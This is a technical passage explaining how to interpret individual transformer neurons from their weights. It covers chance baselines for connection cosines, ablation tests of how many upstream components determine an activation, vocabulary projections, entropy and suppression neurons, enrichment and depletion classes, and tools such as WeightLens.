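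Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angles between random vectors in high dimensions follow a normal distribution tightly concentrated around 90 degrees. They also derived the distribution of the smallest angle among them, and suggested using it to judge which correlations are spurious. Under the normal distribution, if all the vectors were random, a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL would have a cosine above 0.05 in absolute value with about 14,000 of its 300,800 upstream neurons. About 20 would exceed 0.1 and the largest would be near 0.12, so noise alone would produce a top-20 list with cosines between 0.1 and 0.12.

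The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of pairs. It would be about 0.17 over all 46 billion pairs of neurons in GPT-2 XL, and about 0.22 over all pairs in GPT-2 small, which has fewer dimensions. Wang found a far higher value, 0.89, in the trained GPT-2 small.

This baseline is too lenient because trained weight vectors are not random directions. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* examined 12 models and found that, in all of them, the median cosine between a neuron's linear input vector and its own output vector was positive in the first layers and negative in the last ones. For random vectors, it would be close to zero in every layer. If training also clusters the vectors around a few shared directions (anisotropy), large cosines become common even between unrelated neurons. For example, if the vectors in GPT-2 XL lay mostly within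 100 of the 1,600 dimensions, the cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the largest of 300,000 would exceed 0.4.

One improvement is to give the random weights the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified attention heads by the relations between tokens that their weights encode. To check for noise, it applied the same procedure to random matrices matched in this way to each layer. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices were classified as encoding a relation, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. These matrices match the size of the real entries but don't reproduce any shared directions, because each entry is drawn independently.

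Comparing a pair with mismatched pairs from the same model avoids this problem. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) does this for attention heads. It takes the cosine between a head's output and its value vector (the information available for copying) at the same token, then subtracts the output's cosine with the value vector of a randomly chosen earlier token. The paper notes that this removes alignment with earlier values in general but not every source of anisotropy. A similar check for neurons would compare an upstream neuron's cosine with the chosen downstream neuron to its cosines with the others in that layer. An upstream neuron that has a cosine of 0.3 with thousands of neurons in the layer is a poor explanation for any one of them.

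A chance alignment can still have an effect. Neuron C's cosine of 0.05 is only two standard deviations from zero for random vectors in 1,600 dimensions, but its contribution varies more than A's. The variance score measures how much a connection changes the pre-activation, while a comparison with chance helps to judge whether training is likely to have produced the connection.

### Knittel and Pfister's test

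In July 2026, Knittel and Pfister tested how many upstream components are enough to determine a neuron's activation. They ranked the components by the product of squared weight and variance, which they call the relevance score:

relevance = (*ũ* · *v*)² × Var(*c* / *Z*)

The components include neurons and the fixed vectors that make up each attention layer's output. The variance doesn't depend on which neuron in a layer is the target, so scoring all pairs takes little more work than computing the connection weights.

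For each target neuron, they kept the real activations of the highest-scoring components and replaced every other activation with its average over text, which is called mean ablation. They then recalculated the pre-activation:

patched pre-activation = [sum of *c*(*ũ* · *v*) over kept components + sum of *c̄*(*ũ* · *v*) over the rest] / *Z* + *b*′

Here *c̄* is a component's average activation, and *Z* comes from the ordinary run of the model. The replacement always left the token embedding (the token's starting vector) and GPT-2's position embedding unchanged. It changed only what the target neuron received directly, while everything upstream ran as usual.

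Knittel and Pfister did this for every MLP neuron in the four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They estimated the averages and variances on part of the MiniPile training set and ran the tests on separate MiniPile text. MiniPile is a small, varied selection from the Pile.

They compared the patched and real pre-activations by their correlation across tokens, averaged over the neurons in a layer, and by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen token where the neuron is active (activation above 0.5) has a higher patched pre-activation than a randomly chosen token where it is inactive. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

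With 10% or more of the upstream components kept, both measures were high in all five models. With 5% kept, AUROC was still above 0.9 in most layers. Qwen's middle layers did noticeably worse than its early and late ones. In the first layer of each model, the results barely worsened even with 1% kept, because the token and position embeddings largely determine what those neurons do.

This result depends heavily on the ranking. In the middle layer of each model, keeping a random 25% of components gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86. Ranking by variance alone did clearly worse than the full score. Ranking by the size of the connection weight alone, with no activation data, came close to the full score in GPT-2 small, large and XL. In GPT-2 medium and Qwen it did visibly worse than the full score, especially when few components were kept. Knittel and Pfister suggest that activation variances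 are more uneven in those two models, so ignoring them loses more information.

This is encouraging for weight-based lists such as OpenAI's, since GPT-2 XL is one of the models where raw weights did well. But two rankings can select nearly the same thousands of components and still differ in the first twenty, which are the ones a person would read. Knittel and Pfister also didn't test a ranking by cosine.

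They found that relevant components tend to come from nearby layers. When they kept 15% of components, the layers just before the target supplied a disproportionate share. Some layers supplied many components to targets throughout the model, particularly in the upper half of GPT-2. Qwen's neurons relied more on attention, especially in the early and middle layers. In GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen, the selection included almost nothing from the first attention layer. The preference for nearby layers is partly expected because the method counts only direct contributions. If an early neuron acts through an intermediate neuron, the method credits the intermediate one.

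### Restricting every neuron at once

Small errors in every neuron's pre-activation could together ruin the model, even if each would be harmless alone. Knittel and Pfister therefore applied each neuron's own selection in all MLP layers at once, so that errors carried through to the output, and measured how much perplexity rose. They compared this with keeping the same most variable components for every neuron, and with random selection.

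Removing a quarter of the incoming connections did noticeable damage when the selection was random, but left perplexity almost unchanged when it was based on relevance score. Perplexity rose slowly and then faster as more components were removed. The right-hand column below gives the levels at which the damage accelerates and the relevance score starts to lose its advantage over variance alone. The component counts are for a neuron in the last layer and include the attention layer just before it. They are calculated from the sizes of the models.

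| Model | Upstream components | 5% of them | Share kept when damage accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 43,008 | 2,150 | between 10% and 5% |
| GPT-2 medium | 118,784 | 5,939 | between 10% and 5% |
| GPT-2 large | 225,280 | 11,264 | about 15% |
| GPT-2 XL | 377,600 | 18,880 | about 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 133,376 | 6,669 | between 25% and 15% |

The test was harder for Qwen because Knittel and Pfister restricted the inputs to both the gate and the linear branch of each neuron. Still, the larger GPT-2 models needed a larger share of their inputs and had many more inputs to begin with, which isn't encouraging for bigger models. The experiments stop at 1.5 billion parameters and use a single text collection, and Knittel and Pfister say the result may not hold for much larger or instruction-tuned models.

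### How sparse the dependencies are

Knittel and Pfister conclude that neurons depend on a sparse set of earlier components. The set is sparse as a share of the total, but it has too many components for anyone to read all their labels and form an explanation from them. For a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 XL, 5% of the upstream components is nearly 19,000, and 15%, the level at which the whole model's performance starts to degrade, is about 57,000.

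They respond that far fewer components are active on any one text. If 5% of upstream components are active at a given token, and the target neuron depends on 10% of all components, only about 0.5% are both active and relevant. To test this, they kept only the top 15% of activations in each upstream layer, then only the top 5%, and replaced the rest with an average inactive value. AUROC for the middle layers hardly changed. This helps when explaining a single activation on a single text. For our last-layer neuron, though, 0.5% is still about 1,900 components, and different texts will involve different ones.

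The two accuracy measures, correlation and AUROC, are also insensitive to scale. Both could be perfect even if every patched pre-activation varied only half as much as the real one, in which case a neuron might never reach the level at which it becomes active. Such errors do affect the whole-model test, which may be partly why it requires more components than the single-neuron test suggests.

Some of the accuracy comes from the identity of the current token rather than the selected neurons, because the token embedding is always kept. This is clearest in the first layer, where the embeddings account for most of the accuracy and a good result at 1% is not evidence of sparse connections between neurons. For later layers, Knittel and Pfister don't report the accuracy with the embeddings alone, so we can't tell how much the selected components add.

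The experiment shows that the selected components are enough to roughly reproduce the activation, but not that they are necessary. Several upstream neurons may carry much the same information, so a different selection could work as well, and removing one selected neuron might change little. Knittel and Pfister therefore call their percentages upper bounds, and expect that a better ranking, or one that depends on the text, would need fewer components.

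An investigator with a list of 20 upstream neurons can run the same test on just those 20. If the patched pre-activation follows the real one closely, and much more closely than it does with the embeddings alone, the list is a reasonable basis for an explanation. Otherwise, the neuron's behaviour depends on many small contributions that the list leaves out.

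## Reading one neuron's role from its own weights

We can label the neurons at either end of a connection without relying on texts that activate them. To do so, we compare each neuron's input weights and output vector with the model's vectors for tokens, whose meanings we already know.

### From vectors to lists of tokens

OpenAI's README for its GPT-2 XL data, in the copy on Ecosyste.ms, defines two weights between a token *t* and a neuron *n*. In the notation of the neuron-to-neuron formula, they are

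input weight = wte[*t*, :] · diag(ln_2.g) · c_fc[:, *n*]

output weight = c_proj[*n*, :] · diag(ln_f.g) · wte[*t*, :]

Here wte is the table of token vectors, and ln_f.g is the gain of the final normalisation step before the logits. The input weight measures how strongly the token's starting vector drives the neuron. The output weight measures how much each unit of the neuron's activation raises the token's logit, before the division by *Z*. Sorting all 50,257 tokens by each weight gives the tokens that most excite or inhibit the neuron and those it most promotes or suppresses. Researchers call this projecting the neuron into vocabulary space.

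The input list is most reliable in the first layers, where the stream still consists largely of the current token's vector. In later layers, attention heads have added information from other tokens. For example, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6, that respond to the previous token regardless of the current one, which a list of current tokens can't show. The output list is most reliable in the last layer, where only the final normalisation comes between the neuron and the logits. A neuron halfway through the model may act mainly through later neurons and attention heads, and the output list doesn't include those effects.

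Token lists can also describe the input weights of late neurons, but they mean something different there. Near the end of the model, the stream approximates a prediction of the next token, so a late neuron whose input weights resemble the vector for "review" responds when the model is predicting that word, not when it has just processed it. GPT-2 uses the same table to embed tokens and to predict them, so the list looks the same in both cases and we have to use the neuron's layer to tell which meaning applies.

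OLMo-7B has separate input and output tables, which can give different readings of the same neuron. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the model's layer 4 that activates on "Ireland". "Ireland" is among the top tokens for all three of the neuron's vectors when they are compared with the input table, but only the gate vector has an obvious link to Ireland when the output table is used.

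### Neurons that recur across models

Most known weight signatures come from Gurnee and colleagues' search for neurons that different models learn independently. They expected these neurons to be easier to interpret. They used five models with the GPT-2 small architecture and five with the GPT-2 medium architecture. Within each group, the models differed only in their random training seed.

They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four. For each neuron, they averaged its highest correlations, one from each of the other models. They then subtracted the same average computed after randomly mixing the other models' neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. By this standard, which they admit is arbitrary, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about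 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. They tended to have large weights and to activate rarely but strongly, as expected of neurons that each detect a single feature. Many in the first two layers respond to one word or part of a word, so the input list suits them well. In the later layers, almost all of them promote or suppress particular tokens.

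*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the models' prediction loss. But they are a small minority of neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of a network's behaviour.

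### Promoting and suppressing tokens

Suppose a neuron raises the logits of 100 tokens by the same amount and doesn't change the logits of the rest of GPT-2's vocabulary. The skew and excess kurtosis of its output weights make it easy to find. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and excess kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from a few extreme values. Both are zero for a normal distribution, but this neuron would have a skew of about 22 and an excess kurtosis of about 500. If it lowered the 100 logits instead, the skew would be about −22 and the kurtosis would stay the same.

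Gurnee and colleagues call these prediction neurons and suppression neurons. One of their examples affects the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and another suppresses tokens that contain an opening bracket. They also found partition neurons, which raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, for instance separating tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. An even split like this has no skew and low kurtosis, so they identified partition neurons by the high variance of their output weights.

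Prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through GPT-2 medium, until suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. All five seeds had this pattern. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters had nearly the same pattern, so GPT-2's use of one token table for both input and output doesn't explain it.

Suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think they respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and make the prediction less confident. Labels based on output weights can therefore mislead when the neuron feeds into another neuron. A neuron that "suppresses years" is active when a year is likely to come next, and its activation passes that information to the later neuron.

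The evidence for these roles comes from weights and activations, not interventions. The lack of interventions hardly matters in the last layer, because the output weights directly give the neuron's effect on the logits, up to the division by *Z*. In earlier layers, a neuron may have other effects that its output weights don't show.

Gated neurons make the roles harder to assign, because a negative activation turns promotion into suppression. When Gerstner and Schütze looked for prediction and suppression neurons in OLMo-7B, they guessed the usual sign of each neuron's activation from the cosine between its gate vector and linear input vector, though they did not consider this very reliable. Over 99% of the model's 352,256 neurons didn't fit any of Gurnee and colleagues' roles. The exact share depends on the thresholds, which Gerstner and Schütze set high, but a few easily recognised types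 clearly don't cover most of a model.

### Changing the model's confidence

Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 945 in the last layer of one GPT-2 medium model had some of the largest weights in the model, but its output weights varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any probability, so the neuron seemed to do almost nothing. But they suspected that it had some other use, because training penalises large weights.

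They proposed that it works through the final normalisation. A neuron that adds a long vector to the stream increases *Z*, which shrinks every logit. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and so probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If *Z* doubles, the logits fall to 2, 1 and 0 and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the distribution has higher entropy, meaning it is more spread out and the model is less confident.

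To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at larger and larger values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Both *Z* and the entropy rose dramatically, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron in the previous layer, whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886), lowered the entropy. They warned that forcing a neuron to a fixed value doesn't show how the model normally uses it, and they saw some cases where a higher activation reduced entropy.

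Stolfo, Wu and colleagues addressed this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* by mean-ablating neurons and measuring the change in prediction loss, both normally and with *Z* held at its original value. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding *Z* fixed made the effect much smaller, and in some cases removed most of it. This fits Baroni and colleagues' finding that such neurons become inactive in models without a varying denominator.

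Stolfo and colleagues also explained the near-zero output weights. The unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's stream to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. The researchers found similar neurons in several other models, the largest of which was LLaMA2 7B. In one experiment, they ran GPT-2 small on text that repeated itself, which usually makes a model very confident. Preventing a single entropy neuron from becoming more active during the repetition reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally seems to limit that confidence.

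The same work describes a neuron in Pythia 410M whose output weights are misleading in another way. The neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet Stolfo and colleagues found that it brings the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text. This happens because the model already predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. The output weights correctly show which tokens the neuron promotes and suppresses, but whether this moves predictions toward or away from the true frequencies depends on the rest of the model.

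### Switching off attention heads

Attention heads often give nearly all of their attention to the first token of a text but usually copy very little from it. In Gurnee and colleagues' GPT-2 medium model, the median head's output from the first token was 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens. Because a head's attention always adds up to 1, attending only to the first token leaves none for the others, which effectively switches the head off.

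A neuron can cause this if its output vector makes the head favour the first token. To decide where to attend, a head turns the current stream into a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector for each available position. The first token's key is the same on every text, so we can calculate a fixed score for each pair of neuron and head:

score = (query matrix × neuron's output vector) · (first token's key)

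Gurnee and colleagues scaled the output vectors to length 1 and compared their scores with the scores of random directions. A high positive score suggests that the neuron switches the head off, and a strongly negative score suggests that it switches the head on.

High-scoring pairs were checked with path ablation, which removes one component's contribution from the input of another and leaves everything else unchanged. When a layer 4 neuron's contribution was removed from the input of a layer 5 head, the head paid less attention to the first token and its output grew, as expected from the score. The neuron's connection to the head makes its role clear, but an investigator who looked only at the neuron's output tokens or its connections to other neurons would miss that role.

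### A neuron's input compared with its own output

We can learn something about a neuron's role by taking the cosine between its input weights and its output vector. If the cosine is strongly positive, the neuron adds more of the direction it detects, and if it is strongly negative, the neuron removes some of that direction. This doesn't require a token list, so it also works for neurons whose vectors don't match any recognisable set of tokens.

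For gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze compared both reading vectors with the output vector. They treated a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5. For random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions, 0.5 would be 32 standard deviations from zero. The sign of the cosine between the gate and output vectors doesn't matter, because flipping both the linear input vector and the output vector reverses that sign without changing what the neuron does. This leaves six classes. The shares in the last column are calculated from their counts.

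| Class | Linear input and output | Gate and output | What the neuron does when its gate is open | Share of OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Aligned | Aligned | Adds more of the direction that opens the gate | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Aligned | Unrelated | Strengthens a direction if something else opens the gate | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposed | Aligned | Removes some of a direction it detects | 0.2% |
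| Conditional depletion | Opposed | Unrelated | Weakens a direction if something else opens the gate | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Aligned | Adds or removes the gate's direction, depending on the linear input | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes a direction it doesn't read | 54.6% |

Gerstner and Schütze applied this to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with up to about 9 billion parameters. Conditional enrichment dominated the early-middle layers in every model, and the last layers tended towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fell outside the orthogonal class, and up to half did in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons.

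In GPT-2, by contrast, depletion neurons are mostly in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all of GPT-2's most frequently active neurons have input weights nearly opposite to their output vectors, which they described as a mystery. The shift from enrichment to depletion is therefore a finding about newer, gated models, and doesn't help interpret OpenAI's lists for GPT-2 XL.

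Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the enrichment neurons add related concepts early on, while the depletion neurons later remove whatever the model doesn't need to predict the next token. The cosines are rarely close to 1 or −1, which fits the idea that a neuron adds something related to what it reads instead of an exact copy. A neuron might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin". They hadn't yet tested these roles with ablation.

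Their case studies also show how an individual neuron can depart from its class. One enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B behaves as expected, activating where "review" is a likely next word, such as after the description of an e-book, and making "review" more likely still. A depletion neuron in the last layer reads and writes directions related to "again". But when "again" is only weakly expected, the gate falls into the range where Swish is slightly negative, so the neuron reinforces the word instead of removing it. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons that looked interpretable, all from the last few layers, and acknowledge that others may be less clear.

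Many of the neurons they examined also have gate and linear input vectors that are nearly perpendicular but relate to the same concept. They call this double checking. Such a neuron activates strongly only if the input matches both vectors, so it can detect the concept more precisely. Two perpendicular vectors can relate to the same concept because a third vector halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't prove that two vectors have unrelated meanings.

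### Chains that repeat or erase a direction

Enrichment and depletion neurons can make a list of upstream neurons misleading. Suppose an early neuron adds 2 units of a direction when the text is about Ireland, and a late neuron has a connection weight of 1 from it. Between them is a middle neuron that reads the same direction and has an activation equal to the amount present. For each unit of activation, it adds 0.6 units of the direction if it is an enrichment neuron and removes 0.6 if it is a depletion neuron. Ignoring normalisation, the late neuron receives:

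| Middle neuron | From the early neuron | From the middle neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Enrichment | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Depletion | 2 | −1.2 | 0.8 |

With enrichment, both upstream neurons have large positive weights and the same label, "Ireland". The middle neuron only repeats what the early one supplied, so the two are not independent pieces of evidence, although they look like it. To find out how the model recognises text about Ireland, we would have to examine the early neuron's inputs. In models with thousands of enrichment neurons, many of the largest connection weights could come from neurons that repeat a direction like this.

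The mistake could be worse with depletion. The middle neuron activates on text about Ireland and weakens the late neuron's response, but the total effect of Ireland on the late neuron is still positive. The negative connection weight between the two neurons, taken alone, suggests that Ireland inhibits the late neuron. Before interpreting a negative weight, it is therefore worth checking whether the upstream neuron reads the direction that it removes.

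If the middle neuron is a conditional enrichment neuron, a large linear connection weight from the early neuron shows only that the middle neuron can pass the direction on. Whether it does so on a particular text depends on its gate.

A neuron's class isn't enough to show that a chain preserves a direction, because small differences accumulate. Suppose the middle neuron's input weights have a cosine of 0.8 with both the early neuron's output vector and the middle neuron's own output vector. The two output vectors must then have a cosine of at least 0.28. With cosines of 0.7, they could be at right angles, and at Gerstner and Schütze's threshold of 0.5, they could point in partly opposite directions. We therefore have to calculate the connection weight for each pair in the chain.

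### Neurons with unreadable token lists

Many neurons have token lists with no apparent theme. Such a neuron may represent something that no set of tokens describes, or it may mix several concepts that each contribute tokens to the top of the list. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva try to separate such mixtures with their ROTATE method. It starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors and searches for a nearby vector with high kurtosis over the vocabulary. It then hides the tokens most responsible for the high kurtosis and searches again, up to 50 times. Each vector it finds is a "vocabulary channel", ideally with a single theme.

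Avrahamy and colleagues tested this on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each channel, then wrote texts that fitted the description and texts that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. On average, 58% to 71% of channels passed in Llama and about 46% in Gemma, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Sparse autoencoder features matched to the same neurons scored between 33% and 49%.

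A simpler approach, tried on Gemma, was to read off a neuron's top tokens, hide them and read off the next ones. It did no better than chance. If a neuron's first 20 tokens make no sense, reading further down the list is unlikely to help.

In another test, Avrahamy and colleagues matched each strongly activating text to the channel that aligned with it best. Removing that channel from the neuron's gate vector brought the activation on the text close to zero, while removing other channels barely changed it. The drop partly follows from the method, because they chose the channel for its alignment with the text. The small effect of removing other channels is better evidence that the channels are separate.

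ROTATE finds the channels from weights alone, but it still needs activating texts to describe them. The language model that wrote the descriptions saw these texts as well as the channels' top tokens. ROTATE also looks only for directions that strongly affect a small set of tokens. In OLMo-2 7B, output vectors with this property are most common in the middle and final layers, so token lists can be useful well before the end of a model. Entropy neurons and neurons that control attention heads may have little effect on any particular token, so searching for high kurtosis is a poor way to learn what they do.

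## Explaining a neuron from the neurons that feed it

Token lists work best for neurons that respond to particular words. Many neurons respond instead to a combination of features that earlier neurons compute. To explain one of these, we need to know what the earlier neurons respond to and how the later one combines their outputs.

### The procedure

The work has five steps:

1. List the upstream neurons with the strongest positive connections and, separately, those with the strongest negative ones.
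2. Label each neuron on the lists with a short description of what activates it.
3. Group neurons that have similar labels.
4. State a hypothesis about what the downstream neuron computes from these groups.
5. Derive a prediction that could turn out to be false, and check it.

Suppose the first two steps give this result for some downstream neuron (the numbers are invented):

| What the upstream neuron responds to | Connection weight |
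|---|---|
| The word "court" | 1.0 |
| Legal procedure | 0.3 |
| Judges and lawyers | 0.3 |
| Crimes | 0.2 |
| Tennis | −1.0 |
| Basketball | −1.0 |

The three legal neurons probably respond to much the same texts. When all three are active, we can treat them as a single input for legal text with a weight of 0.8, the sum of their weights. The two sport neurons also share a topic, but few texts are about both tennis and basketball, so usually only one of them contributes its −1.0, and the combined −2.0 hardly ever occurs. Grouping neurons therefore depends on how often they are active together as well as on their labels.

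One hypothesis is that the downstream neuron responds to "court" in the legal sense. If so, it should be active on the word in a report of a trial and inactive on it in a report of a tennis match. The tennis report is the better test, because a simpler hypothesis, that the neuron responds to "court" in any sense, predicts activity there. It also helps to write down the prediction before looking at texts that activate the downstream neuron, because short labels are flexible and easy to fit to a result we already know.

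*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed a stricter standard: someone who understands a small group of connected neurons should be able to predict what will change if they edit the weights.

### A car detector in an image model

Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI developed this way of reading weights on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. InceptionV1 is convolutional, so it applies each neuron at every position in the image, each time with input from a small patch of the previous layer. If the patch is five positions by five, the connection between two neurons is a grid of 25 weights. One neuron in the middle layers detects cars. Its strong weights from window detectors are at the top of the grid and those from wheel detectors are at the bottom, so it responds to windows above wheels.

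In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues checked this with feature visualization, generating an image for each position of the grid that matches all the weights there as closely as possible. Across the grid, the images broadly showed parts of windows above parts of wheels. This explanation leads to clear predictions, for instance that a picture of a car should excite the neuron less when it is upside down.

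Curve detectors provide the best evidence that such explanations can be right. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 builds them mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in an earlier layer. An early curve detector with a similar orientation has positive weights along a curve in the grid, while early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights there. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built an artificial network by hand from the core ideas of this explanation. Its curve neurons approximated InceptionV1's across a range of curve sizes and orientations. The explanation is therefore enough to produce roughly the right behaviour, although Olah and colleagues said they didn't understand the role of the real neurons' many smaller weights.

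Voss and colleagues also grouped upstream neurons without relying on labels, by factorising the weights, which means approximating many columns of weights as mixtures of a few shared patterns. The weights into six neurons that detect a change from coarse to fine texture largely reduced to two patterns, one for fine texture and one for coarse. But the method can also group neurons that should be kept separate. Some neurons detect the edge of an object by responding to a change of texture in either direction, and for these, a single pattern mixed upstream neurons that detect opposite changes.

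Neurons in image models are easier to explain from their inputs for several reasons. A grid of 25 weights forms a small picture, and its layout is evidence about what the neuron detects. Wheels and windows are visible parts of a car, so a person can see why they belong together. The car neuron also takes input from only one earlier layer, which has a few hundred neurons.

In a transformer, each pair of neurons has a single connection weight, with no spatial layout. Information about word order and distance reaches an MLP neuron largely through attention heads, so the weight doesn't capture it. The upstream neurons can come from any earlier layer and may represent something like "legal procedure", which has no visible shape. An explanation of a transformer neuron therefore depends more on the upstream neurons' labels and on a correct account of how the inputs combine.

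Even InceptionV1 is only partly readable. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the connection between them combines 25 possible relations, and we can't consider them separately.

### Both inputs or either one

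InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to dog heads facing left and others that respond to dog heads facing right. Later neurons have positive weights from both kinds and respond to a head facing either way. In the "court" example, we assumed that the downstream neuron needs both the word and the legal text. Positive weights alone don't show whether a neuron needs both inputs or only one of them.

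To see this, let each upstream input have an activation of 0 or 1, and ignore normalisation. The input for the word "court" has a weight of 1.0, the one for legal text 0.8 and the one for sport −1.0. The table gives the downstream neuron's pre-activation for two possible biases. With a ReLU, the neuron is active only if its pre-activation is positive.

| Active inputs | Bias of −1.5 | Bias of −0.5 |
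|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "Court" | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Legal text | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| "Court" and legal text | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| "Court" and sport | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal text and sport | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| All three | −0.7 | 0.3 |

If the bias is −1.5, the neuron activates only when both positive inputs are active, and a good label for it would be "a court of law". If the weights are the same but the bias is −0.5, either input is enough, so the neuron responds to any legal text and to the courtyard of a palace.

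With an intermediate bias such as −0.9, "court" alone gives 0.1, which activates the neuron, while legal text alone gives −0.1, which doesn't. Legal text then only strengthens the response to "court", raising it from 0.1 to 0.9.

With a bias of −0.5, the sport input silences the neuron when only one of the positive inputs is active, but not when both are, as they might be in an article about a tennis player's lawsuit. To silence the neuron in both cases, the negative weight would have to be −1.3 or lower. An investigator who sees a large negative weight should therefore compare it with the total of the positive inputs before concluding that one feature excludes another.

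In a real model, the bias stored in the parameters isn't enough to settle the question either. Upstream neurons that the investigator left off the list also contribute, and their average combined contribution shifts the threshold as a bias does. If the stored bias is −0.5 and the unlisted neurons together contribute −1.0 on average, the neuron behaves as if its bias were −1.5 and needs both inputs. Knittel and Pfister found that thousands of components contribute to a typical neuron, so this correction could be large. We have to run the model on text to estimate it.

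The size of the upstream activations matters too. If the "court" neuron typically reaches an activation of 2 instead of 1, it contributes 2.0, which exceeds a threshold of 1.5 without input from the legal neurons. A hypothesis about how inputs combine should therefore use typical activations, divided by *Z*. For a gated neuron, the investigator needs separate calculations for the gate and the linear input.

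### OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI's 2023 release contains most of what the first two steps require. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, the connection lists and GPT-4's explanations use the same numbering by layer and neuron, and other files contain sample texts with activations and basic activation statistics. We can therefore look up GPT-4's explanation of each neuron in a given neuron's upstream list without running the model. We can also use the activation statistics to roughly correct for upstream neurons whose activations hardly vary.

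GPT-4 wrote its explanations from activations, so the connection lists are a separate source of evidence about the same neurons. Bills and colleagues credit Dan Mossing with the interfaces for viewing connection weights and Nick Cammarata with finding interesting connections. Users of the released files have to do the third, fourth and fifth steps themselves.

The labels are the weakest part of this resource. Very few explanations scored 0.8 or higher. If the neurons with those explanations were spread evenly through the upstream lists, a list of 20 neurons would have roughly a 6% chance of containing at least one. The chance may be higher for downstream neurons in the early layers, because OpenAI suspected that later layers are harder to explain. OpenAI also commented that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting ones.

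### WeightLens

WeightLens automates a restricted version of the procedure. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, who introduced it in *Circuit Insights*, applied it to the features of transcoders, the wider and sparser substitutes for MLP layers. It needs no collection of texts and no language model to write the descriptions. It starts at the first layer and works forward, describing each feature in three steps:

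1. It compares the feature's input vector with the model's token vectors and keeps the tokens whose weights are outliers. It does the same with the output vector to find the tokens that the feature promotes.
2. It computes the virtual weights from all features in each earlier layer, picks out those with outlying weights, and adds the tokens that already describe them to the list of candidates.
3. It runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps only those that activate the feature. A final clean-up merges different forms of the same word.

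An outlier here is a weight that exceeds the average by more than a set number of standard deviations. The threshold is 4 for tokens in GPT-2 small, 4.5 for tokens in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and 3 for upstream features in all three models. The threshold for features is fairly low: if the weights from a layer of 16,384 features were normally distributed noise, about 22 would exceed it. For a feature in layer 12 of Gemma, the 12 earlier layers would supply about 265 upstream features by chance. WeightLens therefore relies heavily on the third step, which removes any token that doesn't activate the feature, whatever its weight.

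Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the descriptions with two sets based on activating texts, for about 250 features per layer in Gemma. A language model judged all of them on four measures:

| Measure | What it tests | Result for WeightLens |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether a language model can use the description to write texts that activate the feature | Generally higher |
| Responsiveness | Whether those texts activate the feature more than random texts do | Generally higher |
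| Purity | Whether the feature activates mainly on texts that fit the description | Lower |
| Faithfulness | Whether strengthening the feature changes the model's output as described | Low for every method |

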